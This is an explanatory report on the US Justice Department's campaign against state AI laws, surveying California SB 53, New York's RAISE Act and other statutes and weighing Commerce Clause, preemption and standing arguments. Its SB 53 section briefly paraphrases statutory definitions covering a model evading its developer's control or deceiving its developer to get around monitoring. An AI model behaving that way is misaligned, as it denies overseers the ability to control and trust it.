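The memo's effects were mostly inside the government. In it, Bondi told the department's employees that state AI laws were a priority, made senior officials responsible for challenging them, and gave White House advisers a formal way to suggest targets. She could have done much of this by instructing the Affirmative Litigation Section to prepare a case.

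A named task force could also serve as a warning to state legislators. On March 6, before the department had intervened in any AI case, Axios reported that Republican lawmakers in several states were struggling to pass AI safety bills because of fears of angering the White House. The task force's effect is hard to isolate because White House officials were also pressing legislators directly.

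## State AI laws seen as likely targets

The Justice Department never published a list of the state laws it planned to challenge. Early in 2026 it referred S&P Global Market Intelligence, a business research service, to Bondi's memo, which names no state law. S&P expected the Commerce Department's review of state laws, due on March 11, to guide the task force. In the meantime, lawyers and reporters had to guess the targets from the December 2025 order and from which state laws were new.

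Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination was the obvious guess, since Trump had singled it out in the order. The other guesses varied:

- Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War*, from a law firm, paired Colorado's law with SB 53, California's law on frontier models.
- BakerHostetler's lawyers, in their alert on the memo, republished on Mondaq, named states instead of laws. They thought federal courts in Colorado, California and Texas might become "early testing grounds".
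- AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, listed Colorado's law, New York's RAISE Act and AB 2013, California's law on training data.

BakerHostetler's only stated reason for picking its three states was that each had recently passed AI laws, so its inclusion of Texas is weak evidence that federal officials were considering Texas as a target.

State AI laws of this period mainly regulate the development of the most capable models, automated decisions about people, disclosure, and harmful content or child safety. The table groups the main laws, except Colorado's, by subject.

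| Subject | Law | Who must comply | Penalty | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model development | California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | January 1, 2026 |
| Model development | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers of frontier models | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
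| Automated decisions | Illinois HB 3773 | Employers in Illinois | Back pay, damages and legal fees | January 1, 2026 |
| Disclosure | California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI open to Californians | None of its own | January 1, 2026 |
| Disclosure | Utah Artificial Intelligence Policy Act | Businesses and licensed professionals using generative AI with customers | Fines of up to $2,500 per violation | May 1, 2024 |
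| Harmful content and child safety | California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Private suits for $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | January 1, 2026 |
| Harmful content and automated decisions | Texas HB 149 | Businesses and state agencies | Up to $200,000 per violation | January 1, 2026 |

### California's frontier model law, SB 53

California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It was the country's first frontier AI safety law, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's client alert. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter version, SB 1047. California enacted more than a dozen AI laws around the same time as SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

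The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that legislators wrote these definitions to single out the developers of the most advanced and resource-intensive models.

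Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

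Developers have five main obligations:

- **Safety framework.** A large developer must write, publish and follow a document describing how it tests for catastrophic risk, decides whether to release a model, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.
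- **Transparency report.** Every frontier developer must publish one by the time it releases a new model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- **Reports on internal use.** Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months.
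- **Incident reports.** All frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
- **Whistleblower protection.** No frontier developer may retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also give those staff an anonymous internal channel.

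Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the state attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, and only large developers are liable for it. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. Large developers can also be fined for breaking the frameworks they write for themselves.

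SB 53 looked vulnerable largely because the leaked November draft of Trump's order had attacked California's disclosure rules, and the signed order still targeted compelled disclosure. Manatt expected the Justice Department to argue that a model's outputs are expressive speech and that state rules on them are unconstitutional speech restrictions. That argument fits Colorado's law much better than SB 53, which does not regulate what models output. A compelled-speech case against SB 53 would have to concern the documents it requires from developers. Such a case would have some basis, since a company's published judgment of whether its product could help cause mass deaths is more contestable than a list of ingredients.

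But the law is not an easy target. Developers can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The system cards that many already publish with new models can serve as their transparency reports. Trump's complaint that state rules are hardest on start-ups is weak here, because few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations and the heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. The maximum fine for a violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that could face it.

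California's SB 53 also makes some room for federal rules. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting standard at least as strict as California's, and a developer that follows it is then treated as complying with the state's reporting rules. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract or where federal law preempts it, though the latter would be true without the clause. It also overrides any rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers that California cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025, which prevents a patchwork of local rules within the state.

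SB 53 has been in effect since January 1, 2026. As far as the public record shows, neither the Justice Department nor any AI company had sued to stop it by early December.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump signed his order. The bill originally sent to her was stricter than the final law. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would have applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for their models.

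The technology industry lobbied against the bill, and Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's text. She signed it only after legislators promised amendments. These removed the ban on risky releases, cut the penalties by 90% and used California's two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. Legislators introduced the amendments in January 2026, and AlgeriaTech reports that they were adopted on March 27.

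The amended act has the same basic parts as SB 53: a published safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports. Legislators did keep several stricter provisions:

- Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- A developer must describe its safety measures "in detail", while California asks for its "approach".
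- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the act. Large developers must file disclosure statements with it and pay for its work through assessments. From 2028 it is to publish annual reports on AI safety.

As in California, the attorney general enforces the act and private citizens cannot sue under it. Accredited universities doing academic research are exempt.

Lawyers objected to the RAISE Act on much the same grounds as SB 53, arguing that it compels speech, burdens interstate commerce and conflicts with federal policy. The act also gave the administration a second set of frontier AI rules to cite when it complained of a patchwork of state laws. But that complaint is weaker for these two laws than for most, because New York copied California's definitions and a developer that meets New York's reporting deadline will usually meet California's too.

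An early lawsuit was unlikely because the amended act does not take effect until January 1, 2027. In early 2026, a challenger would have struggled to show the imminent harm that a preliminary injunction requires. OpenAI and Anthropic, which might otherwise have sued and given the Justice Department a case to join, had also supported the act. The department is not known to have challenged the act by early December 2026.

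### Automated decisions about people

The December order's reasoning best fits laws that, like Colorado's, hold companies responsible for different outcomes between groups. Trump's complaint that Colorado's law could force models to produce false results only makes sense against a law of this kind. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require safety documents, and AB 2013 requires a summary of data, but none of the three requires a developer to change what its model outputs.

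Disclosure laws are the next best fit, but the order objects to them because they force companies to speak, not because they affect the accuracy of a model's output.

Illinois has a law with the same feature Trump disliked in Colorado's. HB 3773, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in August 2024, amended the Illinois Human Rights Act to cover AI in employment. It applies to nearly every employer in the state, including those with a single employee for 20 weeks of the year. Employers may not use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, even unintentionally. They also may not use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic, and they must notify workers when they use AI for these decisions.

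A worker who believes an employer has broken the law can complain to the state's Department of Human Rights and may eventually take the case to court. The remedies are the same as for other job discrimination in Illinois, including back pay, actual damages and legal fees. The law sets no separate fine for AI, but a large employer that screens thousands of applicants with one faulty tool could owe far more than a small one.

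BakerHostetler's alert on Mondaq left out Illinois, even though the state's HB 3773 closely matches the order's complaint. One reason for the department not to challenge the law is that federal law contains a similar rule. Under a 1991 amendment to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employment practice that disproportionately affects a protected group can be illegal unless the employer shows that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The Trump administration has told agencies to stop prioritizing such cases, but the statute remains in force. HB 3773 took effect on January 1, 2026, and there is no record of a Justice Department challenge to it.

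### California's training-data law and xAI's suit

California's AB 2013 and Colorado's law are the only ones here that companies challenged early enough for the task force to have joined at the start. Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites before making a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, available to Californians.

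The law covers free and paid systems released since January 1, 2022, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). It applies to individuals and companies of any size that build these systems or substantially modify them, which can include retraining or fine-tuning a model. It has no general exemption for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Trump's point about start-ups is more persuasive here than against SB 53, since a two-person company has to publish the same summary as OpenAI.

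The summary has to cover 12 topics, including:

- who supplied or owns the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- what kinds of data they contain, and roughly how much;
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information;
- when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting;
- whether it cleaned or processed the data, and why;
- whether it used synthetic data, which a computer generates.

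The law exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems that operate aircraft, and defense systems available only to a federal entity.

AB 2013 contains no penalty. A state Assembly committee analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and the state's Department of Justice has requested money to enforce AB 2013 this way. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. It is unclear how a court would count violations if a company failed to post a single summary that millions of people could have read.

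xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The company called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. xAI argues that California is compelling it to speak, that the law is too vague to follow, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets takes its property unconstitutionally.

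California replies that the law asks only for general descriptions, and that xAI has not identified any specific trade secret it would have to publish. xAI answers that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, from an advocacy group that supports the law, objects that much of the material xAI calls secret came from other people. That is true of much training data, but it doesn't refute xAI's argument, because a company's selection of public material can be valuable even when no single item in it is secret.

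Much of the case depends on how strictly judges should examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California wants the more lenient test for factual information about products. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supports the state on this point. It argued in a July brief that the law helps the public make informed choices and does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

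The trial judge, Jesus Bernal, took a position between the two. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a state to have a substantial interest and a rule reasonably suited to it. On March 4, 2026, he ruled that xAI had not shown it was likely to win and denied it a preliminary injunction. California's Department of Justice called the ruling a "key win", according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

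xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and Bernal paused his own proceedings. At oral argument on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. It is a difficult question for the state, because the statute lists topics without saying how much detail each one needs. The court had not ruled by November 28, so developers still had to comply. Its decision will concern only temporary relief.

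The summaries that companies have posted so far weaken xAI's warning about trade secrets. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary lists broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. A rival would learn very little from that. xAI published a similar disclosure while fighting the law, in a frontier AI framework dated December 31, 2025. SB 53 took effect the next day, so xAI seems to have complied with that law in the same week that it sued over AB 2013. If California accepts summaries this general, AB 2013 will place little burden on companies but will also do little to help an artist find out whether a model trained on a particular drawing.

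The Justice Department does not appear to have taken part in xAI's suit against California. Popular AI's account of the appeal, published 12 days after oral argument, describes briefs from xAI and California but none from the federal government. The suit was already pending when Bondi created the task force, and it dealt with compelled disclosure, one of the order's concerns. Bernal's ruling may have made joining the case less attractive, since xAI had just lost at the first stage.

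Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* connects the California case with a second xAI suit, filed in April against Colorado's law. The department did intervene in the Colorado case.

### California's companion-chatbot law

In October 2025, Newsom signed SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that hold humanlike conversations and can sustain something like a personal relationship with a user. The law does not cover ordinary customer-service bots, video-game characters that discuss only the game, or most voice assistants in smart speakers.

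An operator must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It must also have and publish a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and that procedure must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their crisis referrals and safeguards.

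SB 243 is in some ways more vulnerable than SB 53. It regulates what a chatbot tells its users, which invites a First Amendment challenge, and anyone injured by a violation can sue, even if state officials choose not to. But a federal lawsuit over a suicide-prevention law would have been politically awkward because Trump's plans for legislation included a child-safety exemption, although that exemption did not bind the task force.

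The law has been in effect since January 1, 2026, and there is no sign that the Justice Department has challenged it. Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* reports that Newsom has since signed more than a dozen bills on children's online safety, which include a requirement that AI companies build guardrails against teenage suicide and self-harm.

### Texas and Utah

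Both Democratic-led and Republican-led states regulate AI. Texas and Utah, which have Republican governors and legislatures, have AI laws that are narrower than Colorado's.

Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in June 2025. AInauten's *Trump Administration Challenges State AI Laws* notes that it took effect on January 1, 2026, the same day as SB 53. The act applies to anyone who develops or deploys AI in Texas or offers products that Texans use. It forbids them to develop or deploy AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, discriminate unlawfully, or produce child sexual abuse material. State agencies may not use AI for social scoring, defined as rating people by their behavior or personal characteristics in ways that lead to unfair treatment.

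Only the Texas attorney general can enforce the act, and a company gets 60 days to fix a problem before the state can sue. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day. The maximum penalty for a single violation is lower than under SB 53, but the Texas act applies to far more companies.

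An earlier Texas bill, like Colorado's law, would have imposed duties on companies whose AI influenced important decisions about people. Its sponsor, Republican Giovanni Capriglione, replaced it with the narrower HB 149. Under the final act, a disproportionate effect on a protected group is not enough by itself to prove discrimination. A developer therefore has no reason to adjust accurate results to avoid liability, and the December order's main argument does not apply. Texas's inclusion on BakerHostetler's list makes sense only as a sign of how many states had new AI laws.

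Utah acted earlier, with the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which Governor Spencer Cox signed in March 2024 and which took effect that May. The act, which legislators narrowed in 2025, requires a business to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI if the customer clearly asks. Members of licensed professions, such as doctors and accountants, must disclose this without being asked in high-risk interactions, for example when the AI collects health information to give personal advice. A company cannot avoid liability under consumer-protection law by blaming its AI for a false statement. The act also created a state office that can temporarily relax rules for companies testing new AI products.

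A separate Utah law from 2025 covers chatbots that offer mental-health support. Their suppliers must disclose that users are talking to an AI, and generally may not sell or share users' health information. Both Utah laws require disclosures, as AB 2013 does, but a short statement that a chatbot is an AI is about as factual and uncontroversial as a compelled disclosure can be. No federal challenge to the Texas or Utah laws appears in the public record as of early December 2026.

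### Predictions and actual targets

Of the laws named as likely targets in early 2026, which included SB 53, the RAISE Act and AB 2013, the Justice Department is known to have challenged only Colorado's. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that state legislators had repealed that law by July. The second law the department opposed in court, Minnesota's ban on nudification technology, was too recent to have been on the early lists. It passed about three months before xAI sued in July, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

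## The legal grounds for challenging state AI laws

Attorney General Bondi's January memo named two grounds for challenging state AI laws, that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce and that existing federal regulations preempt them. Neither is strong against most of the laws the administration dislikes. The Supreme Court narrowed the first ground in 2023, and the second requires federal rules on AI, few of which exist.

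The Justice Department's lawyers may have reached a similar view. Their Colorado complaint rests on equal protection and does not mention effects on other states, as Jenner & Block observed, although xAI had pleaded a Commerce Clause claim in the same case. In Minnesota, the department backed a free speech claim.

### The rule against discrimination

The core of the dormant Commerce Clause is a ban on protectionism. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), for example, the Supreme Court blocked New York laws that kept out milk from other states unless the farmers had been paid New York's minimum price. The laws worked like a tariff because they took away the advantage of farmers in states where milk was cheaper.

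The main state AI laws don't favor in-state companies over outsiders. Jed Stiglitz, who directs Cornell's Center for Law and AI, told Axios in *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) that the core of the government's argument requires laws designed to do so. A state could still write such a law. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) gives the example of a statute that places heavy duties on out-of-state developers and exempts local ones, and expects a court would strike it down.

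### The balancing test in Pike

A challenger who can't show discrimination has to rely on the Supreme Court's *Pike v. Bruce Church, Inc.* (1970). In that case, a company grew cantaloupes at Parker, Arizona, and trucked them 31 miles to its packing sheds in Blythe, California. An Arizona official ordered it to pack them before they left the state, which would have meant building a shed for about $200,000. The company stood to lose a crop worth $700,000 in the meantime.

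Justice Potter Stewart, writing for the Supreme Court, set out a test for laws that treat local and outside businesses alike and affect interstate commerce only incidentally. Courts uphold such a law unless its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The burden a court will tolerate depends on the kind of local interest at stake and on whether the state could serve it as well with less effect on other states.

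Arizona lost because its interest was so slight. It wanted buyers to know that the company's unusually good melons came from Arizona. Stewart also gave weight to the kind of burden involved, because the Court had long been suspicious of states that require companies to do work locally when they could do it more efficiently elsewhere.

Neither point helps much against a state AI law. None of the laws usually named as targets requires a developer to move its engineers or data centers into the state. Stewart also expressly distinguished Arizona's order from safety legislation, where the Court had long accepted local rules. A state defending an AI safety law would rely on that passage.

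### What the Court decided in Ross

The Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is the harder precedent for the government. California voters had approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in, wherever the farm is. California imports almost all of its pork, so most of the cost would fall first on farmers in other states. The producers estimated that compliance would raise costs at the farm by 9.2%.

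They conceded that the law did not discriminate, and offered two other theories. One was that a state law is almost automatically invalid if its practical effect is to control commerce outside the state. All nine justices rejected this theory. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that income taxes, environmental rules and libel laws all change behavior across state lines, and that such a rule would invalidate many of them.

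The producers also argued that Proposition 12 failed the *Pike* test. They lost on this too, but the justices disagreed about why, dividing over two questions. The case had reached them before any trial, so they were deciding only whether the producers' allegations, if true, would amount to a claim.

| Justices | Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Could a court weigh that burden against Proposition 12's benefits? |
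|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes |
| Barrett | Yes | No |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes |

Five justices therefore saw a substantial burden, and six were willing to balance burdens against benefits, but only four held both views, one short of the majority the producers needed.

Bullock reads the majority opinion to mean that courts will generally uphold a state law unless it purposely discriminates. He is probably right about how courts will rule, but the law is less settled than his reading suggests. Gorsuch himself acknowledged that the Court had left the "courtroom door open" to challenges against laws that do not discriminate, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately to stress that the *Pike* test still applies.

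Justice Amy Coney Barrett's position matters most for AI. She thought courts could not weigh the moral objection to cruel farming against dollars. The benefits of an AI safety law are mainly avoided deaths and property damage, and federal agencies routinely put dollar values on both, so she might be willing to apply the test to such a law. The challenger would then have to show that the law's costs clearly exceed its benefits, which is hard to prove when nobody can measure the risk well.

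The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a think tank that criticizes patchworks of state regulation, described *Ross* as part of "a significant retreat" by the courts from limiting state laws that have effects outside the state.

### Whether one model for every state changes the analysis

The main industry argument comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders. They add that Congress's failure to act does not entitle a state to fill the gap with a sweeping law.

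The argument is strongest when it starts from how companies make these systems. A developer trains a large model once, at great expense, and serves the same model to users in every state. If California told developers how to train the model, Texans would get the California version too. Under Proposition 12, as Gorsuch noted, a pork producer could keep some pigs in larger pens and sell only that meat in California, but a developer can't set aside part of a model in the same way.

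This brings AI closer to a line of transport cases. In *Southern Pacific v. Arizona* (1945), a state limit on train length forced a railroad to break up its trains at the border or run short ones through the neighboring states as well. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), an Illinois rule on truck mudguards differed from other states' rules, and changing the mudguards on the way into Illinois took two to four hours. The Court struck down both laws.

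Gorsuch distinguished these cases in *Ross* by remarking that "Pigs are not trucks or trains". A nationwide online AI service arguably resembles a railroad more than a farm does. Bernard Bell, a law professor at Rutgers, calls internet matters a "natural fit" for these precedents in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eliminating State Law “Obstruction” of National Artificial Intelligence Policy*. His concession carries weight because he opposes the Justice Department's bringing such cases.

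Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion in *Ross*, which three other justices joined, would also help a challenger. He was troubled by the allegation that Proposition 12 would force changes even on farmers who did not want to sell in California. A state rule on training could similarly force changes on a developer's customers in other states.

The reply is that online companies can now treat users differently by state. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* traces the older view, that they could not, to *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997). In that case, a federal judge struck down a New York law on sexual material online, partly because publishers had no practical way to tell who was in New York. Companies can now check users' locations, verify their identities and switch off features for a single state.

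In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring certain pornography sites to verify users' ages, and recognized how much the internet had changed since the Court's early cases about it. The essay treats this as a sign of how judges will now assess burdens on commerce, though *Paxton* was a First Amendment case and did not decide that question.

Each side is right about different laws. A company can block an image tool in Minnesota, or show a warning only to users in Utah, without changing the underlying model. Location checks don't help a company comply with a rule on how to train the model, but few state laws contain such a rule. New York legislators came fairly close with a ban on releasing risky models, which they later removed from the RAISE Act. The laws on frontier models now in force mostly require documents, and a developer can post one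 document for the whole country.

Andreessen Horowitz's other argument, as Bullock recounts it, is that laws like the RAISE Act probably won't deliver the large safety benefits claimed for them. Bullock answers that this is a policy judgment on which New York's legislature disagreed, and doubts that a federal judge would overrule the legislature. The firm's own legal primer, *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, acknowledges that the doctrine leaves states "significant room" to regulate.

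Other critics have looked for a new legal basis. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* draws on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), in which Justice Louis Brandeis distinguished laws that merely burden interstate commerce from laws that obstruct it. The essay proposes that courts ask whether a state law undermines what the union needs to function. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* argues that because the states have equal standing, none may govern conduct in another. It concedes that this limit is hard to define when nearly any digital rule has effects across borders.

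*Ross* leaves some room for such theories. Gorsuch agreed that a state's power has territorial limits, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that laws like Proposition 12 might raise questions under other clauses of the Constitution. A trial judge would probably need a stronger basis than that suggestion to block a statute.

### Preemption without a federal AI law

Preemption looks like the easier ground because a valid federal law defeats a conflicting state law without any weighing of burdens and benefits. But all three kinds of preemption require the government to identify a federal law, and the December 2025 order does not qualify because the Supremacy Clause does not cover a president's policy.

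**Express preemption** is unavailable against most state AI laws because Congress has passed no general AI statute. A few older statutes apply to parts of the field, such as the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which bar states from adding to federal safety requirements for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court applied that bar to a device that the Food and Drug Administration had individually approved, so a state safety rule for AI software inside such a device could fail.

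Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also overrides some state laws. It protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. It is doubtful whether a chatbot's own answers count as someone else's content. The section also has little to do with laws that require safety reports.

**Field preemption** requires either thorough federal rules or a dominant federal interest. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down Arizona's penalty for failing to carry immigration papers because Congress had already created a full registration system.

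Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, comes close to making this argument for frontier models. He wrote in the Yale Journal on Regulation that threats such as AI-assisted bioweapons place their regulation "squarely and exclusively" with the national government. He has also warned a House committee about "parochial, unneighborly state laws". His case for a national policy is reasonable, but the legal argument against Arizona's law relied on an existing federal system, and Congress has not regulated frontier models.

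**Conflict preemption** applies when nobody could obey both federal and state law, or when a state law would obstruct Congress's goals. The second ground is hard to use against strict state AI laws because the goal they obstruct, minimal burdens on AI, was set by Trump's order and not by Congress. Courts also start, at least in name, from a presumption that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers. Bell admits in the last part of his Yale Journal on Regulation series that judges apply this presumption unevenly.

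A president's own policy did defeat a state law in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). The Supreme Court struck down a California law that required insurers to disclose details of policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because it interfered with agreements the president had made with foreign governments to settle such claims. The administration could try to extend this reasoning to AI by arguing that state rules weaken the United States against China. But *Garamendi* depended on actual agreements with other countries, whereas the December order instructs American officials about domestic law. The Court also read *Garamendi* narrowly five years later in *Medellín v. Texas*.

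Bondi's phrase "existing Federal regulations" gives the task force even less basis for a challenge. Bullock argued in November 2025 that if a costly state AI law conflicted with a federal regulation, the companies subject to it could have sued already, and Bullock knew of no such suit against the best-known laws. xAI sued the following month, but it relied on the Constitution rather than a federal regulation.

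### What the two commissions could do

A federal agency can preempt state law with a binding regulation if Congress has given it authority over the subject. In the December order, Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a disclosure standard and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a policy statement on deception.

The Communications Act lets the FCC preempt certain state laws on telecommunications services and information services, but according to Bullock, AI systems fall into neither category under existing precedents. The FCC had never before claimed significant authority over AI development. After the AI Action Plan appeared, its chairman, Brendan Carr, said the agency was "taking a look" at whether the act gave it any.

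Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption, studied the question and concluded that the FCC was highly unlikely to succeed. Bullock quotes him calling the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility" and reports that Harold Feld of the consumer group Public Knowledge essentially agrees. The National Law Review reports that a group of state attorneys general made the same objection in a letter to the FCC.

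Recent Supreme Court decisions make a creative reading of the act even riskier. Since 2024, judges have not had to defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, they also expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Bell thinks preempting state AI laws would arguably qualify as such a matter, especially because Congress had just declined to do it.

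Another agency might be able to set the standard. Under President Biden, a Commerce Department bureau proposed reporting requirements for frontier developers using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry. Bullock calls that attempt controversial and knows of no comparable power at the FCC.

The FTC has a stronger legal basis, since its power over deceptive practices covers most companies, including AI developers. It can also use that power to issue binding rules, through a slow procedure set by statute. A policy statement has much less force, because it explains how the FTC interprets the law but doesn't bind states or judges. A company could still cite one in a lawsuit.

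Bullock thinks Colorado's 2024 law was a bad one but is unconvinced by Trump's theory that such laws make companies deceive their customers. The law covered only *unlawful* differences in treatment or effect, so it could require a false output only if some other valid law already did. A false output also isn't necessarily deceptive, because a company can tell customers enough to keep them from being misled. As far as Bullock could find, the FTC had never used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

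### Whether the United States may sue

Even with a good argument on one of these grounds, the department would have to show that the United States is entitled to sue. It would need standing, which requires a concrete injury, and a cause of action, which is a legal right to bring this kind of claim.

The federal government has little difficulty showing injury in preemption cases, because a state law that conflicts with a federal statute injures its authority to have its laws obeyed. *Arizona* was such a case. Another was the Justice Department's July 2025 suit against California over the state's egg rules, which relied on a federal egg-inspection statute.

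A claim under *Pike* does not rest on a federal statute, so the department would have to plead some other injury, such as damage to the national market or higher prices for the AI that federal agencies buy. The best authority for the first is *In re Debs* (1895). Federal lawyers had obtained an injunction against the leaders of the Pullman railway strike, and the Supreme Court held that the government could go to court to remove obstructions to interstate commerce and the mail. But the defendants were union leaders who were stopping trains, and the Court relied partly on statutes Congress had passed on both subjects. *Debs* therefore gives much weaker support for a suit against a state whose legislature requires paperwork.

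The department would have a harder time establishing a cause of action. A company with a Commerce Clause claim can sue state officials under Section 1983, a civil rights statute that the Supreme Court applied to such claims in *Dennis v. Higgins* (1991). Section 1983 protects only citizens and other "persons," a term that does not include the United States, so the department would have to ask a judge to act under the courts' general power to issue injunctions.

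Courts have given mixed answers to such requests:

- In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court threw out a suit over police abuse. No statute authorized it, and Congress had repeatedly declined to pass one.
- In *Armstrong v. Exceptional Child Center* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Supremacy Clause gives nobody a right to sue. Judges may still block unlawful acts by state officials, but Congress can limit that power.
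- In 2021 the Justice Department sued Texas over an abortion law that private citizens enforced. A trial judge accepted that the United States could sue. The Supreme Court agreed to review the question, heard argument, and then dismissed the case without an answer.

The Philadelphia case looks worst for the task force, because Congress has also declined to override state AI laws. But the decision does not bind courts in most of the country, and the Texas case shows that at least one judge was willing to rule the other way.

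Bell argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that courts should not hear some of these claims. He accepts that the department may sue over laws that discriminate against other states, but he says the Constitution leaves it to Congress to balance state and national interests when laws don't discriminate. He compares the task force's mission with President Truman's 1952 seizure of the steel mills, which the Supreme Court held unlawful. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Bell admits that the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium carries less weight than a statute.

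His other comparison is the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Nixon administration asked judges to stop newspapers from publishing secret documents. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that judges should not grant the executive a ban that Congress had refused to enact. Bell also worries that judges would defer to a president's account of the national interest in a way they never would to a company's, which would make states more likely to lose under the *Pike* test.

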